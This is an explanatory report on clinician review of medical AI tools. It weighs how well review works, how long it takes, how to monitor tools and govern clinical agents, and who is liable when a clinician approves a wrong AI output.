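One reading of this evidence is that mandatory review may eventually reduce accuracy. The AI's error rate falls with each generation of models, and the Microsoft study attributed much of its improvement to stronger underlying models. There is no reason to expect doctors to improve as quickly at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. A statute requiring a clinician to approve every output would still apply after the AI became so accurate that review introduced more errors than it caught, which may already have happened for narrow diagnostic questions.

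The opposing view is that accuracy on prepared cases measures only part of a clinician's work. In a simulation, the AI can request an examination result and receive it, but on a ward somebody has to press on the patient's abdomen and notice that it is rigid. When the Nigerian researchers gave the model the physician's own description of each patient, it still made more than one recommendation per patient that led away from the physician's plan. There may also be no correct answer until someone has asked the patient what she wants, because two treatments can both be medically sound and she may prefer the one that lets her go home. An error rate also doesn't show who will be accountable to her if the treatment goes wrong.

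None of the trials in working clinics compared AI alone with AI under a clinician's review, so nobody has shown that removing the reviewer would be safe for patients. That is a good reason to keep the reviewer for now. The points about examination, consent and context support having a clinician care for the patient, but not necessarily having one approve each output. A radiologist who reads a screening mammogram usually doesn't examine the woman or discuss her wishes, so the review has to be justified almost entirely by accuracy. A doctor who signs a sepsis order can go to the bedside and learn something that isn't in the software's data, and her review is most useful when she does.

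## What makes clinician review effective?

A clinician's employer largely determines how much her review can add to the AI's output. She needs information about the tool and the patient, the competence to judge both, enough time, the authority to refuse the output, and confidence that refusing won't count against her. Too little of any one can make the others ineffective, since even an expert with full information will probably approve the output if she has only thirty seconds to review it.

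### Five conditions on a night shift

When the score rises for the man recovering from bowel surgery, the doctor on call gets a pre-filled order for suspected sepsis. To judge the order, she has to know what raised the score. If the screen shows only a red number, she can't tell a new fever from a mistyped pulse, or see that the model is still using yesterday's blood results. She may also not know how often the tool is right about patients like him. Few rules require developers to disclose this in a standard form, as JCOTS points out, so clinicians may depend heavily on what the company tells them. Many clinical AI tools have also had no rigorous outside validation.

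A competent reviewer knows both the medicine and the tool. A junior doctor may know sepsis mainly from textbooks and may have trained on a version of the software that the hospital has since replaced. An agency nurse may have had no training on the software.

The doctor can cancel the antibiotic order, but the nurse who noticed the man's swollen abdomen may only be able to telephone her. If hospital policy requires antibiotics for a high score unless a consultant agrees otherwise, the doctor also lacks the authority to cancel the order on her own, and the consultant may be asleep.

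Refusing can be risky for her even if no manager is hostile. If she refuses and the man does have sepsis, the record shows her name, the time and the warning she dismissed, whereas if she signs and he is bleeding, it shows that she followed the hospital's protocol. A ban on retaliation, like the one in California's AB 2575, would protect her from punishment by her employer but wouldn't change how that record looks in court. Employers can also apply pressure without punishing anyone. Penda Health's coaching and rankings were reasonable because most of its alerts were sound, but if a tool were bad, the same methods would teach staff to obey it.

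### Minutes per output

Before buying a system, hospitals can check whether clinicians will have enough time to review its outputs by multiplying the number of outputs per shift by the minutes a proper check takes. The figures below are for a doctor who looks after 20 patients on a 12-hour shift. The 4.5 minutes per note is the average from the simulation in which clinicians edited drafted notes. The other figures are assumptions, which a hospital would replace with its own measurements.

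| Output | Number per shift | Minutes to check each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft notes | 20 | 4.5 | 90 |
| Deterioration alerts | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| Draft discharge summaries | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| All outputs | 32 | | 210 |

Reviewing all 32 outputs properly would take the clinician three and a half hours, or 29% of her shift. If she can spare only one hour, she can give each output less than a third of the time it needs, or check some properly and sign the rest unread, and the log will contain 32 approvals either way.

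Hospitals have a reason not to do this calculation. The people JCOTS interviewed in Virginia described reducing clinician burnout as the main business case for AI, so hospitals buy much of it to save staff effort. An AI-drafted note saves the doctor no time if checking it takes as long as writing it, so proper review reduces the benefit that justified the purchase.

Advocates of AI agents sometimes present quick review as an advantage. An opinion article on the physicians' website KevinMD (2026) imagines a doctor whose agent has summarised the overnight admissions, flagged abnormal blood tests and prepared orders by the time he arrives. He "spends five minutes reviewing and signing off". If there were six admissions, he would have 50 seconds per patient to read the summary, compare it with the chart and decide whether the orders were right.

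Following up on alerts can also take up time. The Epic Sepsis Model would raise about 182 alerts per 1,000 hospital stays. Spending ten minutes at the bedside for each would take about 30 hours, or 83 minutes per correct alert. A hospital might consider that worthwhile for a disease that kills quickly, but the time would have to come from other patients, including those whose sepsis the model missed.

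### Redesigning the review

When staff can't check every AI output well, a hospital can change what clinicians see, when they see it, or which cases reach them. Researchers have tested several such designs but have seldom compared them with one another.

One way to make review more effective is to show clinicians how uncertain the AI is. The closest recent test is the 2026 trial with ChatGPT-5.1, in which physicians did better with reliability warnings. Such warnings are useful only if they appear more often on wrong outputs than on right ones. A wrong answer that the model rates as high-confidence will not trigger a warning, and staff will soon stop reading warnings that appear under every answer.

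Hospitals could also have clinicians record their own view before seeing the AI's, so that they have something to compare it with. The 2026 dermatology experiment can't show whether the order matters, because all the physicians answered first. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested both orders in *Who Goes First?* (2022), in which 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to commit to a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong.

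In the earlier formula, committing first seems to raise both c (AI errors corrected) and o (correct outputs overridden). If it raises c from 60% to 80% and o from 3% to 5%, the errors left after review of 1,000 cases fall from 104 to 80 with an AI that is wrong 20% of the time, but rise from 48.5 to 57.5 with one that is wrong 5% of the time. The design therefore suits weaker tools better than strong ones. It also saves little time, because it requires a full assessment of every case.

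Sending only doubtful cases to a human saves time. Suppose the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and 35 of them are among the 200 cases it is least sure about. A clinician reviews only those 200, correcting 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly changing 3% of its correct answers. She leaves 14 errors uncorrected and introduces about 5, and another 15 remain in the cases she doesn't review. The total is 34, compared with 48.5 if she reviewed all 1,000 cases at the same rates, and she does a fifth of the work. The reduction in errors depends on how well the AI's uncertainty identifies its mistakes. If errors were no more common in those 200 cases than in the rest, the total would be about 50, the same as with no review.

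Sweden's breast screening trial used a cautious version of this idea, in which radiologists still read every mammogram. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) went further in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. Their system learned from past cases when to accept the AI's reading and when to defer to radiologists. On stored British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than standard double reading without missing more cancers, and cut radiologists' workload by 66%. However, no radiologist worked with the system, and it might defer the wrong cases at a hospital whose patients or scanners differ from those in the data.

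Penda's clinics reversed the roles and used AI as the second reader. This avoids anchoring the clinician on an AI draft, and if the software misses something, she has at least examined the patient without it. But she may still reject good advice, as Penda's officers often did. The design also saves no labour, because the clinician does all the original work.

Finally, a hospital can insert known errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons into the X-rays of ordinary bags. A hospital could plant a wrong dose in a draft and reveal it as soon as the doctor signs, before it can reach the patient. It would need about 100 planted errors to estimate, within 10 percentage points, the share that staff catch. At two planted errors per 100 drafts, a doctor who signs 30 drafts a shift would take 167 shifts to see that many. Twenty doctors together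 would need eight or nine shifts each. The test is practical for judging a department's review process but too slow for judging one doctor. It also takes up review time and could harm a patient if the hospital failed to withdraw an error.

### Why an override rate proves nothing by itself

Hospitals can collect override rates much more easily than plant errors, because the software already logs each click. But very different situations can produce the same rate, as these invented examples of 1,000 outputs show.

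| Situation | Wrong outputs | Overrides | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate tool, careful reviewer | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Poor tool, inattentive reviewer | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Unreliable alert, careful reviewer | 880 | 900 | 20 |
| Unreliable alert, reviewer who dismisses at random | 880 | 900 | 196 |

An override rate alone doesn't show whether clinicians are reviewing a tool's output carefully. A rate of 1% might mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody is checking it. A rate of 90% almost certainly means that the tool is bad, but staff may be filtering its alerts skilfully or ignoring them. The unreliable alerts in the table are false 88% of the time, like those of the Epic Sepsis Model, so even a perfect reviewer would override most of them.

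To tell these situations apart, someone has to judge whether the decisions were right. The hospital can have independent clinicians review a random sample of outputs, as Penda's expert panel did with 1,000 alerts. The sample must include outputs that staff accepted, because all 90 remaining errors in the second row are among them.

A change in the override rate is more informative than its level. If overrides fall from 20% to 5% in the month after a software update, the hospital has reason to investigate, because the model may have improved or a staff shortage may have left clinicians less time to disagree with it.

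### Checking the tool as well as the case

A hospital can find the cases a model misses by running it silently before launch, with nobody acting on the output, and comparing its alerts with what happened to the patients. This form of local validation can quickly expose a very bad tool. If a model caught 22 of 66 sepsis cases among 1,000 stays, its estimated detection rate would be 33%, with a plausible range from about 22% to 45%. That is enough to reject a vendor's claim that it catches most cases. Checking whether the model works equally well for a subgroup, such as pregnant women, would take many more patients.

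*Clinical Domain*, a textbook chapter on AI in academic hospitals, reports that a sepsis platform at the Cleveland Clinic identified 46% more cases than older tools, with a tenth as many false alerts, across more than 760,000 patient encounters. The chapter credits local validation before launch and continued monitoring afterwards, and says hospitals more commonly rely on vendor accuracy figures that don't hold up locally. The results come from the hospital itself, can't separate the effect of validation from that of a better model, and don't show that more patients survived.

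Hospitals also have to decide how well an algorithm must perform. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies, asked whether 95% accuracy would be enough for a sepsis algorithm, or 80%, or 70%. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said, according to Tanner. The questions are hard partly because accuracy is a poor measure for an uncommon condition. If 66 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, a program that never raised an alarm would be 93.4% accurate. A hospital would do better to set separate limits for missed cases and false alerts.

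An AI tool's performance can also decline after launch, for example when a laboratory changes how it reports a test. Monitoring means repeating the comparison with outcomes at intervals, though incident reports can reveal a problem sooner. Staff will mostly report errors they can see, such as a dangerous dose in a draft, so these reports are unlikely to show when the tool failed to raise an alarm.

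The hospital needs a way to switch the tool off. Someone on duty at night must have the authority to do it, and staff must know how to work without it. A ward that has stopped teaching nurses to score vital signs by hand may be unable to safely switch off the model that predicts when patients will deteriorate.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most large American hospitals, recommended much of this in guidance it published with CHAI in September 2025. CHAI (2025) presented the guidance as a basis for hospitals' internal governance. Its seven elements include ongoing quality monitoring and voluntary reporting of safety problems (Becker's Hospital Review, *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*). It also calls for policies on local validation (the trade magazine 24x7) and formal teams to manage AI (the Pennsylvania hospital association HAP, *5 Fast Facts*, 2025).

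In June 2026 CHAI released playbooks that turn the guidance into practical steps, and a week later the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for hospitals. The playbooks cover oversight committees, risk assessments and supervision of vendors, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman. The certification standards include governance, data management, bias and monitoring, but the programme does not certify individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Certifying hospitals rather than products is sensible, since a tool that works in one hospital may fail in another. But a hospital can be certified for having a process to find bad tools without anyone having shown that the tools it uses are good.

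### Agents that act before anyone looks

Much of this oversight is designed for software that gives advice and a clinician who acts on it. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a chapter in the same textbook, argues that governance at most academic hospitals does not suit AI agents, which might message a patient, request an insurer's approval and update a medication list without a person approving each step. A clinician may have no chance to intervene before a wrong step causes harm.

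The American Medical Association released a framework on this in October 2026, which does not bind hospitals or developers. The framework requires an AI agent to have evidence behind it before it performs clinical functions, and to keep performing well afterwards. Its four questions cover which tasks an agent may do, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions (Vaidya, 2026, *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*). An agent's authority thus depends on its record rather than on the presence of a supervisor.

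Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a more detailed scheme with five levels, from providing information to managing care adaptively. They classify each action within its workflow rather than the product as a whole, so one agent could be allowed to send reminders but not to change a dose. If the conditions that justified a permission no longer hold, the system should withhold the action, drop to a lower level or stop. For example, a hospital could have its software turn the pre-filled sepsis order back into a plain alert whenever recent blood results are missing. Liu and Liu say the scheme still needs independent testing and accept that lower levels of autonomy may remain the right choice.

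Checking a sample of an agent's work afterwards is a weak substitute for prior approval when serious errors are rare. Suppose an agent renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 500, or four a month. A doctor who reads a random 5% of renewals, the lower figure in Utah's plan for Doctronic, would find one about every five months, assuming she recognised it. By then the agent would have made about 20. Reviewers would find more if they concentrated on risky medicines and patients who had complained.

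### Can required oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. He argues that this ineffective oversight creates a false sense of security, which lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms they would otherwise have had to justify and "shirk accountability" when the algorithms cause harm.

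Green wrote about government, but parts of his argument apply well to hospitals. Although clinicians reviewed the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts, hospitals adopted it widely without independent testing. Under its exemption, the FDA accepts the promise of clinician review in place of its own examination of the tool.

His claim about human ability is harder to apply fully to clinicians. An official who checks a benefits decision may see only the file that the algorithm used, while a doctor can examine the patient. The results for clinicians are also mixed. Abolishing review of dictated notes, for instance, would leave patients worse off.

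Green also does not propose letting algorithms decide alone. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both for public review before using the algorithm. A hospital could meet the first two requirements with a silent trial and planted errors. Clinician review would then count as a safeguard only where the hospital had measured how well it works, and a tool that was safe only with a perfect reviewer would not be used on patients.

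Current American practice lacks public oversight, since the Joint Commission's programme is voluntary and hospitals largely judge their own tools. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) found governance uneven across the state's institutions. It recommended minimum legal standards for validation and for humans in the loop, reporting of adverse events, and an agency that could investigate complaints and impose penalties. It also suggested phased deadlines and lighter requirements for some organisations. A small rural hospital may have neither the data scientists nor enough patients to validate a sepsis model, and a uniform rule could force it to choose between an untested tool and none.

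## Who is liable when a clinician approves a wrong AI output?

Suppose the man recovering from bowel surgery develops sepsis, but the hospital's model gives him a low score. The doctor on call sees the score, attributes his fever to the operation and moves on to another patient. By morning the man is severely ill, and two days later he dies. His family could sue the doctor, the hospital and the developer. American courts would mostly apply the ordinary law of negligence and product liability, since few liability rules deal specifically with medical AI.

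To win a negligence claim, the family must prove that the defendant owed the patient a duty of care and failed to meet it, and that the failure caused his death. *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of teaching slides by the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello, uses a similar case. Her "Mr. Park" has also just had surgery, and his vital signs were already unusual. A model that checks 60 factors every 15 minutes raises no alert, and he is severely septic by the time his nurse notices.

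### The claim against the doctor

The family would have to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care. Courts traditionally compared a doctor's conduct with what others in her specialty customarily did. In 2024 the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, adopted a stricter test based on what similar providers regard as competent. As Mello quotes it, "It should be no defense that many other providers render similarly deficient care." If every doctor on the ward glanced at the score and moved on, the older test might excuse her, but the newer one might not.

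The claim is strongest if the man had obvious signs of infection, because a competent doctor would have examined him whatever the score. It is weaker if the signs were subtle and the score was the main evidence. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) says that AI tools work better for some groups of patients than for others, which makes it hard to prove that a doctor should have known the output was unreliable for a particular patient. The doctor may therefore be easier to defend in cases where the model was especially misleading.

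The family must also prove that earlier treatment would probably have saved him. Causation can be hard to prove in sepsis cases even without AI. According to the legal network ALFA International, the Alabama Supreme Court in November 2023 reversed a jury's verdict against a hospital because the plaintiff's experts had not adequately shown that sepsis caused the death.

### The claim against the hospital

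An employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work even if it did nothing wrong itself. This rule usually covers nurses, but many American hospital doctors are independent contractors or work for a separate medical group, and states differ on when the hospital is liable for their negligence.

The hospital may also have been negligent in choosing, installing or monitoring the model. In Mello's example, nurses used a simpler calculator to screen every patient at the start of a shift until the hospital replaced that routine with a model that was more accurate overall. She asks whether the hospital should have told nurses to use the model only as a supplement, and what it told them about the model's performance.

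If a silent trial before launch had shown that the model caught only a third of sepsis cases, the hospital would struggle to explain why it went ahead. If the hospital never ran a trial, the family could argue that a careful hospital would have, and might cite the Joint Commission's guidance as evidence. Such guidance is voluntary, but it can still influence a jury.

In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, which Mello and Guha describe, the plaintiffs alleged that the hospital had failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. They could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice, which in many states spares plaintiffs extra procedural requirements. In Alabama, patients may bring product claims against a hospital but must still prove a breach of the standard of care, according to Bloomberg Law's *Product, Warranty Claims Reinstated Against Alabama Hospital* (2024),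 which covers a death after a contaminated infusion.

### The claim against the developer

Product liability law lets people sue a manufacturer over a defective design or an inadequate warning. The first obstacle is that courts have been reluctant to treat software as a product because it isn't physical. That is changing as companies build software into cars and other machines. Mello told Stanford Medicine that case law already defines autonomous driving software as a product.

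Most states also require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable, safer alternative design. The family must show how and why the model produced the wrong score, not just that the score was wrong. They would probably need access to the model and its training data, and an expert who could explain both. Federal law also blocks some state-court claims over devices that the FDA has reviewed. Holland & Knight's *Digital Health Liability Law in Flux* (2026) points out that it is unclear how that rule applies when a developer keeps updating the software.

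The developer's most natural defence is that a trained professional stood between its product and the patient. Courts accept a version of this defence for prescription drugs, called the learned intermediary rule. The manufacturer's duty to warn is limited to advising the prescribing doctor, as Bradley's *Alabama chapter of DRI's Product Liability Defenses* (2019) explains, and the doctor decides what is right for the patient. The comparison with a sepsis model is imperfect because a doctor chooses a drug and can read its label, whereas the hospital chose the model and the doctor may never have seen the developer's documentation.

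The closest real case is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, which the Alabama Supreme Court decided in 2023 (judgment on Justia). Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a clinic for heart screening after his father died of a congenital heart defect. Staff tested him and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software labelled each result normal or abnormal under fixed protocols. It labelled his heart ultrasound normal. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner gave him a clean bill of health. He died 17 days later of a congenital heart condition.

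His widow's negligence claim against HeartWise failed. Under HeartWise's licence, the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", and the court held that interpreting scans and making diagnoses were the doctors' responsibility. But the court noted that she had not accused HeartWise of entering data wrongly or using inaccurate protocols, which were its responsibility. Nor had her experts faulted the software's design. A family that could prove the model was defective might have a stronger claim, even under the same licence. The court let her fraud claim over HeartWise's advertising continue. It also revived her negligence claim against the clinic and its doctors on procedural grounds, without deciding whether they had been careless.

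In *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, the law firm Hogan Lovells suggests that developers could reduce their legal risk by making clear in marketing and training that AI is an adjunct to independent medical judgment. Hospitals support the same defence when they assure patients that a clinician always makes the final decision.

The European Union has made it easier to bring claims against developers. Its new product liability directive, discussed in Crowell & Moring's *Unhappy Consumers Will Drive the Next Wave of AI Lawsuits*, expressly treats software as a product. The directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

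### How the doctor's share grows

A developer that owes the patient a duty can still argue that the doctor's decision was a superseding cause, a later act that breaks the legal link between the developer's fault and the death. Courts generally accept this argument only if the later act was hard to foresee. For example, a driver who injures a pedestrian usually remains liable if a doctor then treats the injury badly, because careless treatment is a foreseeable consequence of putting someone in hospital.

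On that reasoning, the defence should usually fail for a sepsis score, because the developer sells the score for doctors to use and experiments have repeatedly found that doctors accept wrong outputs. The defence would be stronger if the doctor had ignored an explicit warning, such as one that the model was unreliable in the first days after surgery. California's AB 2575 included a limit on defences based on a clinician's failure to override AI.

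If the developer escapes liability, the hospital and doctor may have to pay more. Suppose a jury awards $1 million and assigns 40% of the fault to the developer, 35% to the hospital and 25% to the doctor. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the hospital owes $350,000 and the doctor owes $250,000. If the judge instead dismisses the developer before trial, and the jury divides all the fault between the other two in the same proportion, the hospital owes about $583,000 and the doctor about $417,000.

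### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish (2016) argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. John Naughton's newspaper column *Moral crumple zones* mentions the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian. The Uber driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge the company.

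The doctor in the sepsis case only partly fits this description. She did not choose the model and could not see why the score was low, but she could have examined the patient. The term would fit better if the model had ranked the man so low that he never appeared on her list, and his family sued her for failing to see him.

There are too few court decisions to show how often clinicians take the blame for AI errors they had little control over. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 cases and found 51 decisions on physical injuries involving AI or other software, including some from outside medicine. Most concerned ordinary software, and courts did not appear to distinguish it from AI. The review dates from early 2024, but the law firm Hogan Lovells still describes little case law on injuries from AI tools.

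The existing decisions give the crumple zone idea mixed support. In *Sampson*, the developer escaped the negligence claim and the doctors didn't, which resembles a crumple zone, but these doctors had plenty of control. The two of them owned the clinic and had chosen to license the programme, and one testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died. The widow's own cardiology expert blamed the clinic for screening a 29-year-old with a programme meant for people in their fifties.

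In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a court upheld a claim against the developer of drug-management software that allegedly led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't. The user's error was part of the case against the software. In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, a patient died of a morphine overdose after someone made a mistake reprogramming an infusion pump, and the defendants were physicians, a technician and a clinic. None of the three cases clearly shows a blameless clinician being held liable for a faulty machine.

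However, published decisions are a poor guide to what usually happens. Most malpractice cases settle privately, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, so outsiders don't know how hospitals, insurers and developers divide the cost. Settlements can also affect doctors differently from companies. If an insurer pays a claim on behalf of a named doctor, the payment goes into a national database that hospitals must check before they let her practise there, but a software company's confidential settlement isn't recorded in it.

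The family could also lose its claims against the doctor, the hospital and the developer. A jury might find that the doctor reasonably trusted a tool more accurate than the one it replaced, and that the hospital had tested it properly. It might also find that the developer had disclosed the tool's limits and left the decision to the doctor. Each finding could be sound by itself, but together they would leave an accountability gap.

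### Mock jurors and radiologists

Because there are so few real verdicts to study, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes the best-known experiment, published by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues in 2025. In it, 652 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and 682 read about one who missed a cancer. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about the AI, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

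| What the mock jurors learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Radiologists fared worst when they disagreed with an AI that turned out to be right. In the brain bleed case, the share of participants siding with the patient was nearly 17 percentage points higher than when the radiologist used no AI. Telling participants the AI's error rate helped the radiologist, perhaps because it reminded them that the AI also makes mistakes. In the cancer case, this information made a difference of only six or seven points, which could be due to chance with about 136 people in each group.

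The doctor in the sepsis case agreed with an AI that was wrong. The experiment suggests that her agreement with the AI would neither help nor hurt her much unless the jury also heard how often the model misses cases. A low miss rate could help her a great deal, but her lawyer would have little to present if the model misses two-thirds of sepsis cases.

In a second study, published in March 2026, the researchers tested a possible remedy using the same brain bleed case, with an AI that correctly flagged the scan. When the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, according to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. When the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions. Forming an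 opinion before seeing the AI's output may therefore protect a doctor in court, whether or not it makes her more accurate. AJMC (2026) notes that it is unknown whether a second reading also helps when the AI misses the abnormality.

Baird worries that radiologists will stop disagreeing with AI because the legal risk is too great. Patients would then have more unnecessary scans and tests.

A larger study found a weaker version of the same pattern. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 2021 American experiment and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after her doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on her chemotherapy dose. They then rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was,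 from 1 to 7.

When the AI recommended the standard dose, 1,202 American adults rated doctors who accepted the advice 5.45 on average and those who rejected it 4.74. The 248 German physicians gave average ratings of 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, neither group rated accepting the advice much differently from rejecting it. So agreeing with AI seems to help a doctor mainly when the advice matches standard care. If standard care for a feverish surgical patient is to look for an infection, a low score from the AI may not protect a doctor who didn't look.

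These participants all read a short description and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which facts influence people than of how often doctors would lose lawsuits.

### What the AMA proposes

*Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the AMA published a liability framework for clinical AI on 29 October 2026. The framework gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when they have little control over how others develop and deploy it.

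Two weeks later the AMA called for state and federal laws on the subject. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, sets out what it wants from each party:

- **Physicians** would have legal protection when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended.
- **Developers** would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Claims over faulty products would go to them instead of becoming malpractice suits.
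- **Hospitals and health systems** would be responsible for harmful errors when they require staff to use a particular product. The same would apply to insurers and vendors.

In its framework, the AMA also objects to vendors' indemnification clauses, which oblige one party to a contract to cover another's legal losses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). If the hospital in the earlier example had agreed to indemnify the developer, it would pay the developer's $400,000 as well as its own $350,000, even though the developer built the faulty model. Mello and Guha think hospitals can often negotiate better terms because many developers are competing for their business. They suggest that developers should pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals for poor deployment or misuse. A small practice may have less bargaining power, and an employed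 doctor usually has no part in the negotiation.

The AMA represents physicians, who would pay less under its proposal. Other groups also prefer rules that put the burden on others. Hospitals, which complain that some legal definitions of AI misplace responsibility, generally want developers to monitor how the systems perform. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

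The AMA is right that developers and hospitals can test a model on thousands of patients and a doctor can't. Making developers and hospitals pay for the model's failures would encourage them to test it. But only the clinicians on duty that night could examine the man, and a broad liability shield would give them less reason to. *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*, in Medical Economics, reports that one speaker told physicians who use AI that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes".

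The shield might also protect fewer doctors than the AMA hopes. Developers have a strong incentive to describe a sepsis score as an aid to independent judgment. If they do, a doctor who accepted a low score without examining the patient would not have used the product as intended.

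## How do laws define clinical AI, and which tools do they cover?

A hospital's duties can depend on whether the law counts a piece of software as AI. Lawmakers have defined AI by how the software works, by what clinicians use it for, and by how much its output matters to the person concerned. A sepsis model is AI in the ordinary sense, but laws may differ on whether they cover a drug-interaction alert or a points-based score.

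### By how the software works

The most widely copied definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The 2023 version defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The European Union's AI Act uses almost the same words. In 2024, California adopted a shorter version without the list of outputs.

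Which tools these definitions cover depends largely on the word "infers". A learned deterioration model plainly infers a patient's risk. A drug-interaction alert looks up two medicines in a table, and it is debatable whether a look-up is an inference. The preamble to the EU's Act excludes systems that only carry out rules people wrote. But it also treats some software that reasons from expert knowledge as AI, so an alert that weighs a patient's kidney function, age and other medicines might qualify even if pharmacists wrote every rule. Neither the OECD's definition nor California's contains the exclusion for systems that only carry out rules people wrote.

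Legislators can use one such definition for every industry, but how a tool works is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A law that covered only learned systems would include a hospital's email spam filter. It would also put duties on a hospital that used the commercial Rothman Index but none on a hospital that used the original NEWS, though the two scores did about equally well at Yale and nurses might respond to both in the same way.

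### By what clinicians use it for

Federal civil-rights law covers clinical tools almost regardless of how they work. A 2024 rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) bars hospitals and others that receive federal health funding from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". HHS first proposed the term "clinical algorithm", according to National Law Review. The final definition covers "any automated or non-automated tool, mechanism, method, technology, or combination thereof" that supports clinical decisions, as quoted in Crowell's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. It is meant to cover everything from flowcharts and clinical guidelines to complex algorithms, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care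 Decision Tools, Including AI*.

The rule's specific duties apply to far fewer tools than its definition covers. Such a broad definition would be impractical if it came with heavy duties. Under HHS's *45 CFR 92.210* (2024), a hospital must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure one of the six protected characteristics and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. NEWS2 uses only vital signs, so the rule requires little of a hospital beyond not using it to discriminate. The deterioration model eCARTv5 uses demographics, so the hospital has to consider whether those inputs disadvantage anyone.

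The rule's purpose is also narrow. A model that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in every group of patients would probably comply.

A second federal definition is based on both what a tool does and the technology it uses. HHS's health IT office, known as ONC, runs a certification programme for electronic health record software, and hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. ONC distinguishes two kinds of decision support. Evidence-based tools apply written rules. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) gives the example of a prompt to book a follow-up appointment within 12 weeks, in line with national recommendations. Predictive tools use "algorithms or models that derive relationships from training data" to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. ONC's *Decision support interventions* says that the developer is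 responsible for deciding whether its product fits the predictive definition, and that ONC doesn't check.

From January 2025, developers who supplied a tool classed as predictive with certified software had to manage its risks and disclose 31 facts about it, including its intended use, its training data, how they validated it and how well it performs. These disclosures are known as model cards.

ONC finalised a deregulatory rule called HTI-5 on 26 October 2026. The rule removes both duties from 28 December (Nonalgorithmic, 2026, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*). It also cuts 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The government expects total savings of $1.55 billion.

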